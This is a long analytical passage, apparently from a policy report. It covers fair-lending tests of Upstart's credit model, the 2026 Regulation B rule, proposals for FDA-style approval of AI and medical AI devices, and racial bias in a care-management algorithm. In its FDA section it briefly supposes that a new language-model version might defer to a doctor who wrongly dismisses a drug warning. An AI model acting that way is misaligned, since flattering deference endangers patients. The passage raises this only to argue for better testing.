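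Outside the mortgage market, lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race, and federal rules generally bar them from asking. Relman Colfax used estimates from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

probability of group, given surname and place ∝ (share of the surname in that group) × (share of that group living in the place)

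Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. The monitor would count this person as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one. The monitor did not test for disparities against American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants, because the estimates for those groups are too unreliable.

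Estimating race from names and addresses can make a real disparity look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. Every applicant is either Black or white, and half have an 80% probability of being Black while the other half have a 20% probability. If these probabilities are correct and, within each race, approval is unrelated to name or address, the probability-weighted approval rates are about 56% for white applicants and 52% for Black applicants. The measured ratio is 0.92 because each weighted group includes many people from the other group. The error is smaller if approval mostly depends on things that vary by neighborhood, since the estimates then capture more of the difference.

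Better data would solve this problem. The monitor and the parties recommended that lenders publish loan-level data, including borrowers' self-reported race, for personal loans, car loans and credit cards, as they already do for mortgages.

### Measuring the disparity

The monitor used two measures:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

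standardized mean difference = (average outcome of the protected group − average outcome of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome among all applicants

The ratio suits yes-or-no decisions, while the standardized difference suits outcomes on a scale, such as interest rates. Upstart's process produces both kinds of outcome. Its model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or repay early, a pricing program converts this prediction into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects anyone whose rate exceeds the maximum of every eligible bank. A disparity may therefore appear more in approvals at a bank with a low maximum and more in interest rates at a bank with a high one.

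A disparity led to a search for alternatives only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The monitor counted a disparity as large enough if the ratio of approval rates was below 0.90 or the standardized difference in interest rates was above 0.30. It chose 0.90 rather than the four-fifths (0.80) threshold used in employment because a lender can build and test alternatives to an automated credit model more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test. The interest-rate threshold seems lenient. If Black borrowers pay 22% on average, white borrowers pay 20% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the standardized difference is only 0.25, although the gap costs a Black borrower about $200 a year on a $10,000 balance.

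The monitor did not adjust for income or credit scores at this stage, because a lender might be able to replace them with less discriminatory criteria. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate and does not by itself show that the lender broke the law.

Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in early 2021 and early 2022. No other group the monitor tested had a ratio below 0.90, and no difference in interest rates exceeded 0.30. The monitor also looked for close proxies, inputs that help a model predict mainly because they stand in for a protected characteristic. It found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not use its method to examine the combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model forms internally.

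### Searching for an alternative

The monitor searched for a less discriminatory model by retraining with many subsets of Upstart's existing inputs and different training settings, then measuring each model's accuracy and disparities. The search used estimated race to compare models, but no model received race as an input. The monitor would reject an alternative that performed meaningfully worse, failed ordinary validation, or created a new significant disparity for another group. It would accept a model that raised Black applicants' ratio from 0.68 to 0.88 while lowering women's from 0.99 to 0.98, since women's ratio would remain well above 0.90.

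A hypothetical lender illustrates the possible benefit of accepting a small loss of accuracy. The lender has 8,000 white applicants and 2,000 Black applicants, earns $900 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,720 (59%) |
| Black applicants approved | 960 (48%) | 1,070 (53.5%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.91 |
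| Defaults | 288 (5.0%) | 301 (5.2%) |
| Profit | $3.20 million | $3.13 million |

The alternative costs the lender about $63,000, or 2% of its profit, and 110 more Black applicants get loans. Random variation alone could easily move the default rate by 0.2 points from one year to the next, so the lender might never notice the difference. If the forecast is right, the lender would still lose $63,000 a year on average. Thirteen more borrowers would default, which harms them as well as the lender.

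Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compared Upstart's own model with two models that the search produced, Model 2 and Model 4.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | 0.90 or higher for every group |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
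| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained directly from either model, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model did, which suggests that its extra errors were mostly in predicting early repayment. Those errors cost investors interest but do not harm borrowers. Model 4 missed more of the people who went on to default, but was also less likely to flag people who would repay.

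The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same method on future versions.

### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the one about how much accuracy an alternative could lose. The monitor had measured how much the current model's average error was likely to vary from one set of test data to another. This standard error was 10 points, so the monitor would accept any alternative whose average error was at most 10 points higher. Upstart instead measured the differences between the two models on the same sets of data.

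These methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the current model's errors on five test sets are 100, 120, 90, 110 and 80, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average error of 105 is within one standard error (about 7) of the current model's average of 100. Upstart would object that the alternative did worse on all five sets.

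Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, because it removes the variation that affects both models. The monitor wanted to establish whether a loss of 5 points matters to the business, which the comparison doesn't show. The monitor's interval isn't a good measure of that either, because its width depends partly on the amount of test data. With the 15 or more test sets that Upstart used, the interval would have shrunk to about 5 points, which the monitor thought too narrow, and Model 2 would only just have passed.

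A better limit would be based on the loss of accuracy that the lender tolerates elsewhere. The monitor reports that some lenders accept a drop of up to 5% in an accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and might apply the same limit to less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart argued that it could tolerate a smaller drop than a bank because it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. The estimated 3.6% loss of profit makes that a serious concern, but the estimate assumes that the current model's forecasts are true and leaves out the profit from rejected applicants who would have repaid.

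Requiring an alternative to be exactly as accurate would nearly always favor the existing model, because its developers have optimized it for that measure of accuracy. The monitor warned that under such a rule even an elaborate testing program could become "window-dressing". In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive replied that the company's own measures "achieve the same fairness objectives". The monitor did not verify this. Upstart had developed a search method in which a second model detects disparities and feeds corrections back during training. Citing operating costs, the company generally planned to use this method only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and would normally use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90.

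Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program that would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by census tract. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

### New data and ways to game the test

The monitor tested whether a loss of accuracy would persist on later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of the five subsets. This supports the monitor's view that small differences in testing may not last, but the evidence is weak. The monitor had used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to drop, so the alternative had benefited indirectly from the later loans.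 The test also covered only one quarter and only people Upstart had approved.

A gain in fairness can also disappear on new data. Suppose a lender tries 100 models that all have a true ratio of 0.80, and tests each on a different sample of 1,000 Black applicants and a much larger number of white applicants. The best of them will show a ratio of about 0.87 by chance. The effect is smaller when the models share one sample, because their errors are related. Even then, the lender should choose a model on one set of applicants and measure its ratio on another. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* also argues that a formal definition of a less discriminatory model has problems without held-out data. It identifies mathematical and computational limits on the search for such a model but considers them weak.

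A lender could also improve its ratio without lending to anyone new. In the hypothetical above, the current model approves 960 of 2,000 Black applicants. If the lender's marketing steered away 400 applicants whom the model would have rejected, the model would approve 960 of 1,600, or 60%, the same rate as for white applicants. The ratio would rise from 0.80 to 1.00 with no change in the model. The monitor warned that marketing can distort results in this way and recommended testing marketing too, although its work covered only the model.

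The lender also chooses the accuracy measure and how widely to search. An outside monitor can challenge these choices, but the Upstart case suggests that the monitor needs access to the data and enough time to finish its work before the model changes.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Upstart and the monitor both assumed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibited unjustified disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that rejects this reading, and it took effect on July 21. The rule amended Regulation B, which implements the act, by removing language about an "effects test" and stating expressly that the act does not allow one. According to Husch Blackwell, the agency took this position for the first time in nearly 50 years. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed it.

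The CFPB's argument relies mainly on the wording of the statute, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The agency concludes that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). It also contends that the act lacks language found in some other anti-discrimination laws (WBK, *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*). When the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on that act's phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, and the credit law has no such phrase. The rule also follows a 2025 executive order directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement*, 2026).

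Critics can point to the old official commentary on Regulation B, which said Congress intended the effects test to apply to credit, and to court decisions that had allowed such claims. Rouzer (2026) adds in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that mortgage lenders still deny applicants of color more often than white applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. This disparity is a reason to keep the protection, but it doesn't address the argument about the text, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages anyway.

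On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged the CFPB's rule in federal court in Massachusetts. Their lawyers come from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which was also a party to the Upstart agreement. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so neither the old commentary nor the new rule will settle the matter.

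The suit also challenges the rule's two other main changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which could make it easier to improve a ratio through marketing. The other limits special purpose credit programs. For-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Upstart's proposed program selected people by census tract, so it is less clear whether the new limits would have stopped it.

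### What survives

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans to buy, improve or repair a home. It doesn't cover most car loans, credit cards and personal loans, but lenders still may not use race or a close proxy for it in those decisions, because that is disparate treatment. At Upstart, the disparate-impact test found the gap in approvals, while the search for proxies found nothing. A lender that tested only for what federal credit law still prohibits could therefore have missed the gap.

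Private plaintiffs can still argue that the credit act itself covers disparate impact. They may have trouble recovering anything for the period when the rule was in force, because the act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

State law may fill some of the gap, but it is also being challenged in court. In September, Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association had asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. A search like the monitor's uses race to compare models but not to judge applicants. The legal risk to lenders of running such a search will depend partly on whether courts treat that use of race as a race-conscious choice.

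### The search with a language model

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and letters and recommend whether to approve each applicant. The lender can still calculate an adverse impact ratio from the recommendations, as before, but it has no fixed list of inputs from which to remove those that cause a disparity. If it deletes a college's name from the file, the model may still infer the college from a payment to its alumni association. Experiments that change only the stated race in a mortgage file can show whether race changes a model's recommendation, but not whether a neutral criterion disproportionately excludes Black applicants.

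The easiest alternatives to test are different instructions. A lender could instruct the model to be cautious about irregular income, or to average income over 12 months. The second instruction could help people with seasonal jobs without mentioning any protected group. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the lender would need to run each prompt on each file several times. Running 200 prompts on 5,000 files three times each would produce 3 million answers, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. With so many prompts, the best one might have scored well by chance, so the lender would also need to check it on a separate set of files.

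Fine-tuning, or further training the model on the lender's own examples, is closer to what the monitor did with Upstart's model. The lender can fine-tune an open-weight model or use a vendor that offers the service. It can also try other vendors' models, though a fair comparison would have to include price, security and reliability as well as accuracy. The law is unsettled on how many vendors a lender must try.

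A language model's accuracy is harder to measure than an ordinary credit model's. If a lender uses loans from 2019 to test a language model trained in 2026, the model's training data may include information about the 2020 recession, so its forecasts will look better than they should. The lender could use only loans made after the model's training data ends, but would then have to wait months or years to see who defaults.

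If a lender used a language model, outsiders might find it easier to search for alternatives. The monitor had to build a copy of Upstart's model before it could test alternatives, but a plaintiff who obtained a lender's prompt and files could rent the same language model and try other prompts within days. The lender could also change its prompt in minutes, so it would need to run the disparity test automatically with every change. Otherwise, its results would go out of date even faster than the monitor's did.

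## Medical device authorization and proposals for an FDA for AI

The FDA can keep a medical device off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, whereas bank examiners usually review models that banks are already using. For this reason, people who want governments to approve AI models before release often cite the FDA. In May 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that the top priority should be a safety review like the FDA's. The comparison can mislead, however, because the FDA reviews most software much less strictly than it reviews new drugs.

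### Intended use, risk class and routes to market

Under the statutory definition quoted in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency infers that intention mainly from the maker's claims. A language model sold as a general writing assistant is not a device, even if doctors ask it about their patients' symptoms, but the same model becomes one if the company advertises it for diagnosing pneumonia.

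The intended use also determines the tests. If a maker says its device is for detecting pneumonia in adults, it has to test the device on adults with and without pneumonia, and reviewers can judge whether the error rate is acceptable for that purpose. How much evidence the maker needs depends on the device's risk class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Device | Usual route | What the maker must show |
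|---|---|---|
| Class I (low risk) | Usually no review before sale | It follows general rules on manufacturing and labeling |
| Class II (medium risk) | 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate |
| Low or medium risk, with no predicate | De Novo | General rules, plus any special ones the FDA sets for this type of device, reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
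| Class III (high risk) | Premarket approval | The maker's own evidence reasonably assures safety and effectiveness |

In a 510(k) application, the maker shows that its product has the same intended use as the predicate and that any technical differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. It can often do this by testing software on stored scans, without showing that patients fare any better. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, warns of "predicate creep", in which successive devices drift away from the use the agency originally approved. Performance could also drift. Suppose the share of tumors detected falls by 1 percentage point with each of five successive products, and reviewers accept each drop as too small to matter. Because they compare each product only with the one before it, they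 never assess the 5-point drop from the original to the fifth.

For AI devices, the FDA recommends test data that the maker did not use in training, generally from different hospitals. Even a good trial can miss rare injuries. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a hypothetical trial of software that guides a robotic arm to draw blood, with 50 patients at each of 15 sites and a target accuracy of 98%. With 750 patients, the maker could estimate accuracy to within about a percentage point, but if no patient suffered nerve damage, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

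### Reporting and recall

The FDA relies on reports of harm after a device goes on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Reporting works best when a failure is visible. A nurse will notice if a robotic arm injures a patient, but if software misses a tumor, the patient may not find out for two years and may never learn that software read the scan. The FDA suggests that makers who plan to update AI devices explain how they will track diagnostic errors that don't qualify as reportable events.

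In a recall, the manufacturer removes a product from use or corrects it. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one when a device would probably cause serious harm or death. For software, the correction may be an update. A company that runs a language model on its own servers could replace a faulty version in hours, but the developer of an open-weight model can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

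### A change control plan, step by step

A maker that significantly changes a device normally needs a new authorization, which is a poor fit for software that improves with more data. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. The agency reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that it covers all three routes that involve review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three parts of a plan from the 2024 version: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an impact assessment.

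One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyzes a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones here are invented.

The maker first states that it will retrain the model on more patients to reduce false alarms. The device now detects 90% of unstable episodes and gives a false alarm in 10% of stable hours. The maker commits to significantly fewer false alarms and a detection rate no more than 3 percentage points below the original. It also states how often it will update the device, whether updates install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "improve the model" would be too vague.

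The protocol then covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. Suppose the retrained model detects 895 of the 1,000 episodes in the test data, or 89.5%. The true rate is plausibly between 87.6% and 91.4%, entirely above the limit of 87%. False alarms fall from 500 to 400 in 5,000 stable hours, more than chance would explain, so the maker can release the update. If the test had included only 400 episodes with the same 89.5% detection rate, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 86.5%. The update would have failed, and the maker would have had to record the failure and keep the old version in use.

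The FDA recommends comparing each update with the original device as well as with the latest version, which prevents a slow decline in performance. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, a device that lost 2 points in each of five updates would fall from 90% to 80% without exceeding a 3-point limit per update.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests address the risks. Fewer false alarms should make nurses more likely to respond to real ones. But if most of the new training data comes from older patients, the model might get worse at detecting trouble in younger ones while its overall detection rate stays the same, so the maker should test the model separately on younger patients.

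The maker in the FDA's example then discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan has no test for prediction, so the maker needs a new authorization before advertising this ability. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

### A language model that changes every few weeks

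Suppose a company sells hospitals a device that reads patients' records and warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The device runs on a language model rented from a developer that releases a new version every three weeks. None of the FDA's examples involves a language model, but they suggest what a plan could cover.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| A new version of the language model that passes fixed tests for missed and false warnings | Probably |
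| New instructions that reduce false warnings | Probably |
| Records from another brand of hospital software | Probably |
| Better warnings for children, if the authorized use already includes them | Possibly, with enough data on children |
| Recommending a replacement drug | Probably not, because this is a new use |
| A version for patients to use themselves | No, because it introduces new risks |
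| A new version that the developer installs without notice | No, because the company can't test it first |

The problem in the last row may be the most common. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a model provider's new release can change how a regulated product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same. Like a bank that licenses a model, the product's maker would need either the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one or its own copy of an open-weight model.

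Testing every version would also take a lot of doctors' time. A release every three weeks means about 17 a year. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 test records, one round takes about 330 hours, and a year's testing would occupy roughly three full-time doctors. Testing more versions also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If all 17 were slightly too inaccurate and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 58% chance that at least one passed. The company could avoid much of this by updating twice a year, since the FDA doesn't treat skipping a planned change as a breach.

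The company also has to predict what might go wrong, which is harder. The intensive-care model still does the same job after training on more data, but a new version of a language model might be better at finding drug interactions and also more inclined to agree with a doctor who wrongly dismisses a warning. The tests would catch this only if someone had thought to check for it.

### Where the FDA stands on generative devices

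The FDA is still deciding how to review devices built on generative models. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee first discussed them in November 2024, according to Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025). A second meeting, on November 6, 2025, dealt with mental health. The FDA's summary of that meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), records that the agency had by then authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition. In other fields, foundation models have reached the market through narrow uses. In 2025 the company Aidoc announced clearance for software that uses its own foundation model to flag rib fractures on scans. Reviewers of that product only had to judge how well it found rib fractures.

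Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about Therabot, a therapy chatbot. His team's early versions, trained on support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective answers, so experts wrote new training material by hand. In a randomized trial, users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially. The trial shows that a generative device can be tested clinically, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's particular methods from the benefit of having something to talk to. FDA staff raised similar questions about control groups, blinding and how long a trial must last.

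Several speakers worried about what would happen after authorization. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, said that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially with the FDA's resources. Two speakers from MIT wanted makers to let independent researchers test each system with simulated patients in crisis. This seems a practical answer to part of Zuckerman's objection, because researchers could repeat the tests after every update without putting patients at risk.

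In 2026 the FDA made it easier for some software to avoid review. Under a 2016 law, software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the recommendation itself. Software for patients can still be a device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

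The agency first issued this guidance on January 6 and replaced it on January 29. The main change, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the FDA now generally won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it leaves undefined. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without asking for public comment. They also note that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that the guidance could lead to wider use of language models in radiology.

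The hospital's tool for summarizing records could well fall outside device regulation under these conditions, particularly if each statement links to the original note. But as with the bank's memos, links don't show what the summary leaves out, such as an allergy. Independent review is therefore weakest for omissions, which are among the errors most likely to hurt someone.

On January 7 the FDA withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. On August 18 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors, so a device that practices medicine could be regulated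 by both the FDA and the states, or by neither. In September, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) described a pilot in which such products could reach patients before their makers prove they are safe. If that description is right, the pilot gives up premarket proof of safety, the feature of FDA regulation that AI reformers most want to copy.

The FDA received hundreds of comments on its August paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is a good argument about the model itself, but a hospital knows its own patients better than the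 developer does.

### Evidence on the regime itself

Muehlematter and colleagues (2021) found that about nine in ten of 222 AI devices the FDA authorized between 2015 and early 2020 came through the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with earlier products. The Ada Lovelace Institute bases its proposal on the review of Class III devices, but by its account only about 2% of stand-alone medical software is in that class. The FDA's experience with AI is therefore mostly with a lighter review than the one the institute wants to copy.

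Makers of medical AI devices seldom publish strong evidence for them. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation began. Only 17 of the 130 summaries reported that the maker had considered results for different demographic groups. FDA reviewers may have received more evidence than the public did, but a hospital choosing a product has only the public summary. Wu and colleagues also trained models on X-rays from one hospital to detect collapsed lungs, and found that the models performed worse at other hospitals.

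Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at recalls among 950 AI devices authorized up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. These figures suggest that reviewers miss some problems that soon become apparent in use. They don't show how many patients were harmed, and a device may avoid a recall because nobody monitors it closely enough to notice its errors.

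None of these studies can measure how many bad products the FDA keeps off the market. The best-known example of such a product is the drug thalidomide, which the agency declined to approve in the early 1960s and which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. No comparable case is known for AI software, and most software never undergoes a review as demanding as a drug's.

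### Proposals to approve foundation models

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and possibly as dangerous. It recommends that developers notify a regulator before large training runs and obtain approval before putting a foundation model on the market. The process would include outside audits. Existing sector agencies would separately approve risky uses. In the running example, one regulator would approve the language model, and others would approve the hospital's and the bank's tools.

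Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Ezell reached a more cautious conclusion in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier models badly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms. Risks can also spread beyond the product's users, and many companies contribute to the finished system. Carpenter and Ezell would learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods before relying on approval.

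The two works agree about most of the difficulties, but Carpenter and Ezell want better tests to exist before approval is required, while the Ada Lovelace Institute expects the requirement to lead to them. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the institute that because companies carry the burden of proof, they have an interest in "educating the FDA about the technology". The agency's history partly supports this, since drug makers had to show safety from 1938 but Congress did not require substantial evidence of effectiveness until 1962. However, regulators in 1938 could define the product and see who had taken it, which is much harder with a language model that thousands of companies have built into their software.

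Later proposals are narrower. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for serious consideration of approval regulation, but only for the largest AI projects, which would need permission before large-scale training and again before deployment. It also sets out preparations governments should make first, so it accepts part of Carpenter and Ezell's argument about timing. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) puts more weight on the information the FDA makes companies produce. An AI regulator could demand similar information without the power to refuse a license. The federal review of frontier models in 2026 is voluntary, so it does not fully provide either power.

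### Many uses and no agreed endpoint

The most basic objection to these proposals is that foundation models have no single intended use, which already makes it difficult to apply sector rules to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that the FDA already handles technologies with many uses, such as gene editing, by making developers specify a use before human trials. This supports approving uses one at a time, but does little to justify approving a model before anyone has chosen a use.

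A better reply is that the regulator could test for particular dangers instead. The FDA already assesses whether some new drugs are likely to be abused, although no maker intends that use. An AI regulator could likewise test whether a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The result would be the same whether a bank or a hospital used the model. Approval on this basis wouldn't show whether a hospital's tool handles drug allergies correctly, so the hospital would still have to test it.

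The regulator would also need an endpoint, the outcome a trial measures, such as deaths or the number of heart attacks. For the weapons question, it might measure how much the model improves untrained people's performance on a harmless substitute task. Suppose 20% of participants succeed without the model and 30% with it. With enough participants, scientists could measure that difference fairly precisely, but they couldn't tell from the experiment alone whether it is too large. Drug reviewers can weigh side effects against the benefit to the same patients, whereas an AI model's benefits go to millions of ordinary users and its harm could fall on people who never used it.

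Supporters can answer that the FDA also starts with broad criteria and makes them more specific as evidence accumulates. This is a reasonable way to begin if the regulator admits that its early approvals mean little more than that it looked for certain dangers and didn't find them, since the public might well take approval to mean more.

### Capacity, delay and incumbents

The FDA had about 18,000 employees in 2022 and a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, roughly half of it from fees on the companies it oversees. A new AI agency would have far fewer people and would have to compete with AI companies for experts. If it covered only the largest models, it would also have far fewer products to review, and the companies that train those models can afford substantial fees. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than independence. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about a quarter of the FDA's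 advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, even though the field has many university experts to choose from. Independent advisers would probably be harder to find in AI, because much of the relevant knowledge is inside the few companies that the agency would regulate.

Requiring approval for AI models could protect large developers from smaller competitors. If approval cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triple the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting smaller projects would solve most of this problem as long as size remains a good guide to danger. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models more cheaply, the regulator will have to either exempt some dangerous models or make small companies pay for approval.

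Delay is harder to avoid because, as with validation at a bank, the approved model would lag behind the newest one whenever a review took longer than the gap between releases. Some of that delay is intended, since it gives reviewers time to find dangers before the model spreads. But it also makes users wait for improvements, including safety fixes. A change control plan could reduce the delay for minor releases, because the developer could agree on tests with the regulator in advance and release any version that passed. The plan would work poorly for major releases, since developers release them largely for their new abilities, and under the FDA's rules a significant new ability is a reason for another review.

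A regulator could instead license the developer and trust it to test its own models. The FDA tried something similar in a pilot that assessed software companies as a whole, but ended it in 2022 after concluding that it would need new legislation. At the 2025 FDA meeting, one software executive urged the agency to reconsider that approach. Licensing developers would reduce delay considerably, but the regulator would be relying on the companies that have the most to gain from a release.

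Approval may also make it harder for injured people to sue. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the same meeting that companies might use authorization as a defense against lawsuits. Medical device makers already can, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal premarket approval blocks many state-law claims by injured patients. A law creating an AI approval agency could prevent this by stating that approval is no defense. That provision would matter most in the early years, when the agency's tests were least reliable.

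## Bias testing in health care: the care-management algorithm

FDA authorization does little to reveal bias, and many prediction tools that hospitals use never go through device review. Hospitals are therefore mostly left to check for themselves whether a tool works equally well for all their patients. The best-known check of this kind is a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm was biased even though it was accurate at the task its developer had trained it for.

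### The algorithm and the data

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals and insurers used to find patients for care-management programs. These programs give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals try to enroll the patients who will benefit most, and assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

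The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, drugs, costs, age and sex but not race, to produce a risk score. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically identified the patient for enrollment. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrollment.

Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

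### Illness at equal scores

If a risk score means the same thing for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average:

average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of white patients with score R

At the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients were less healthy on these measures too. Based on earlier diabetes research, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

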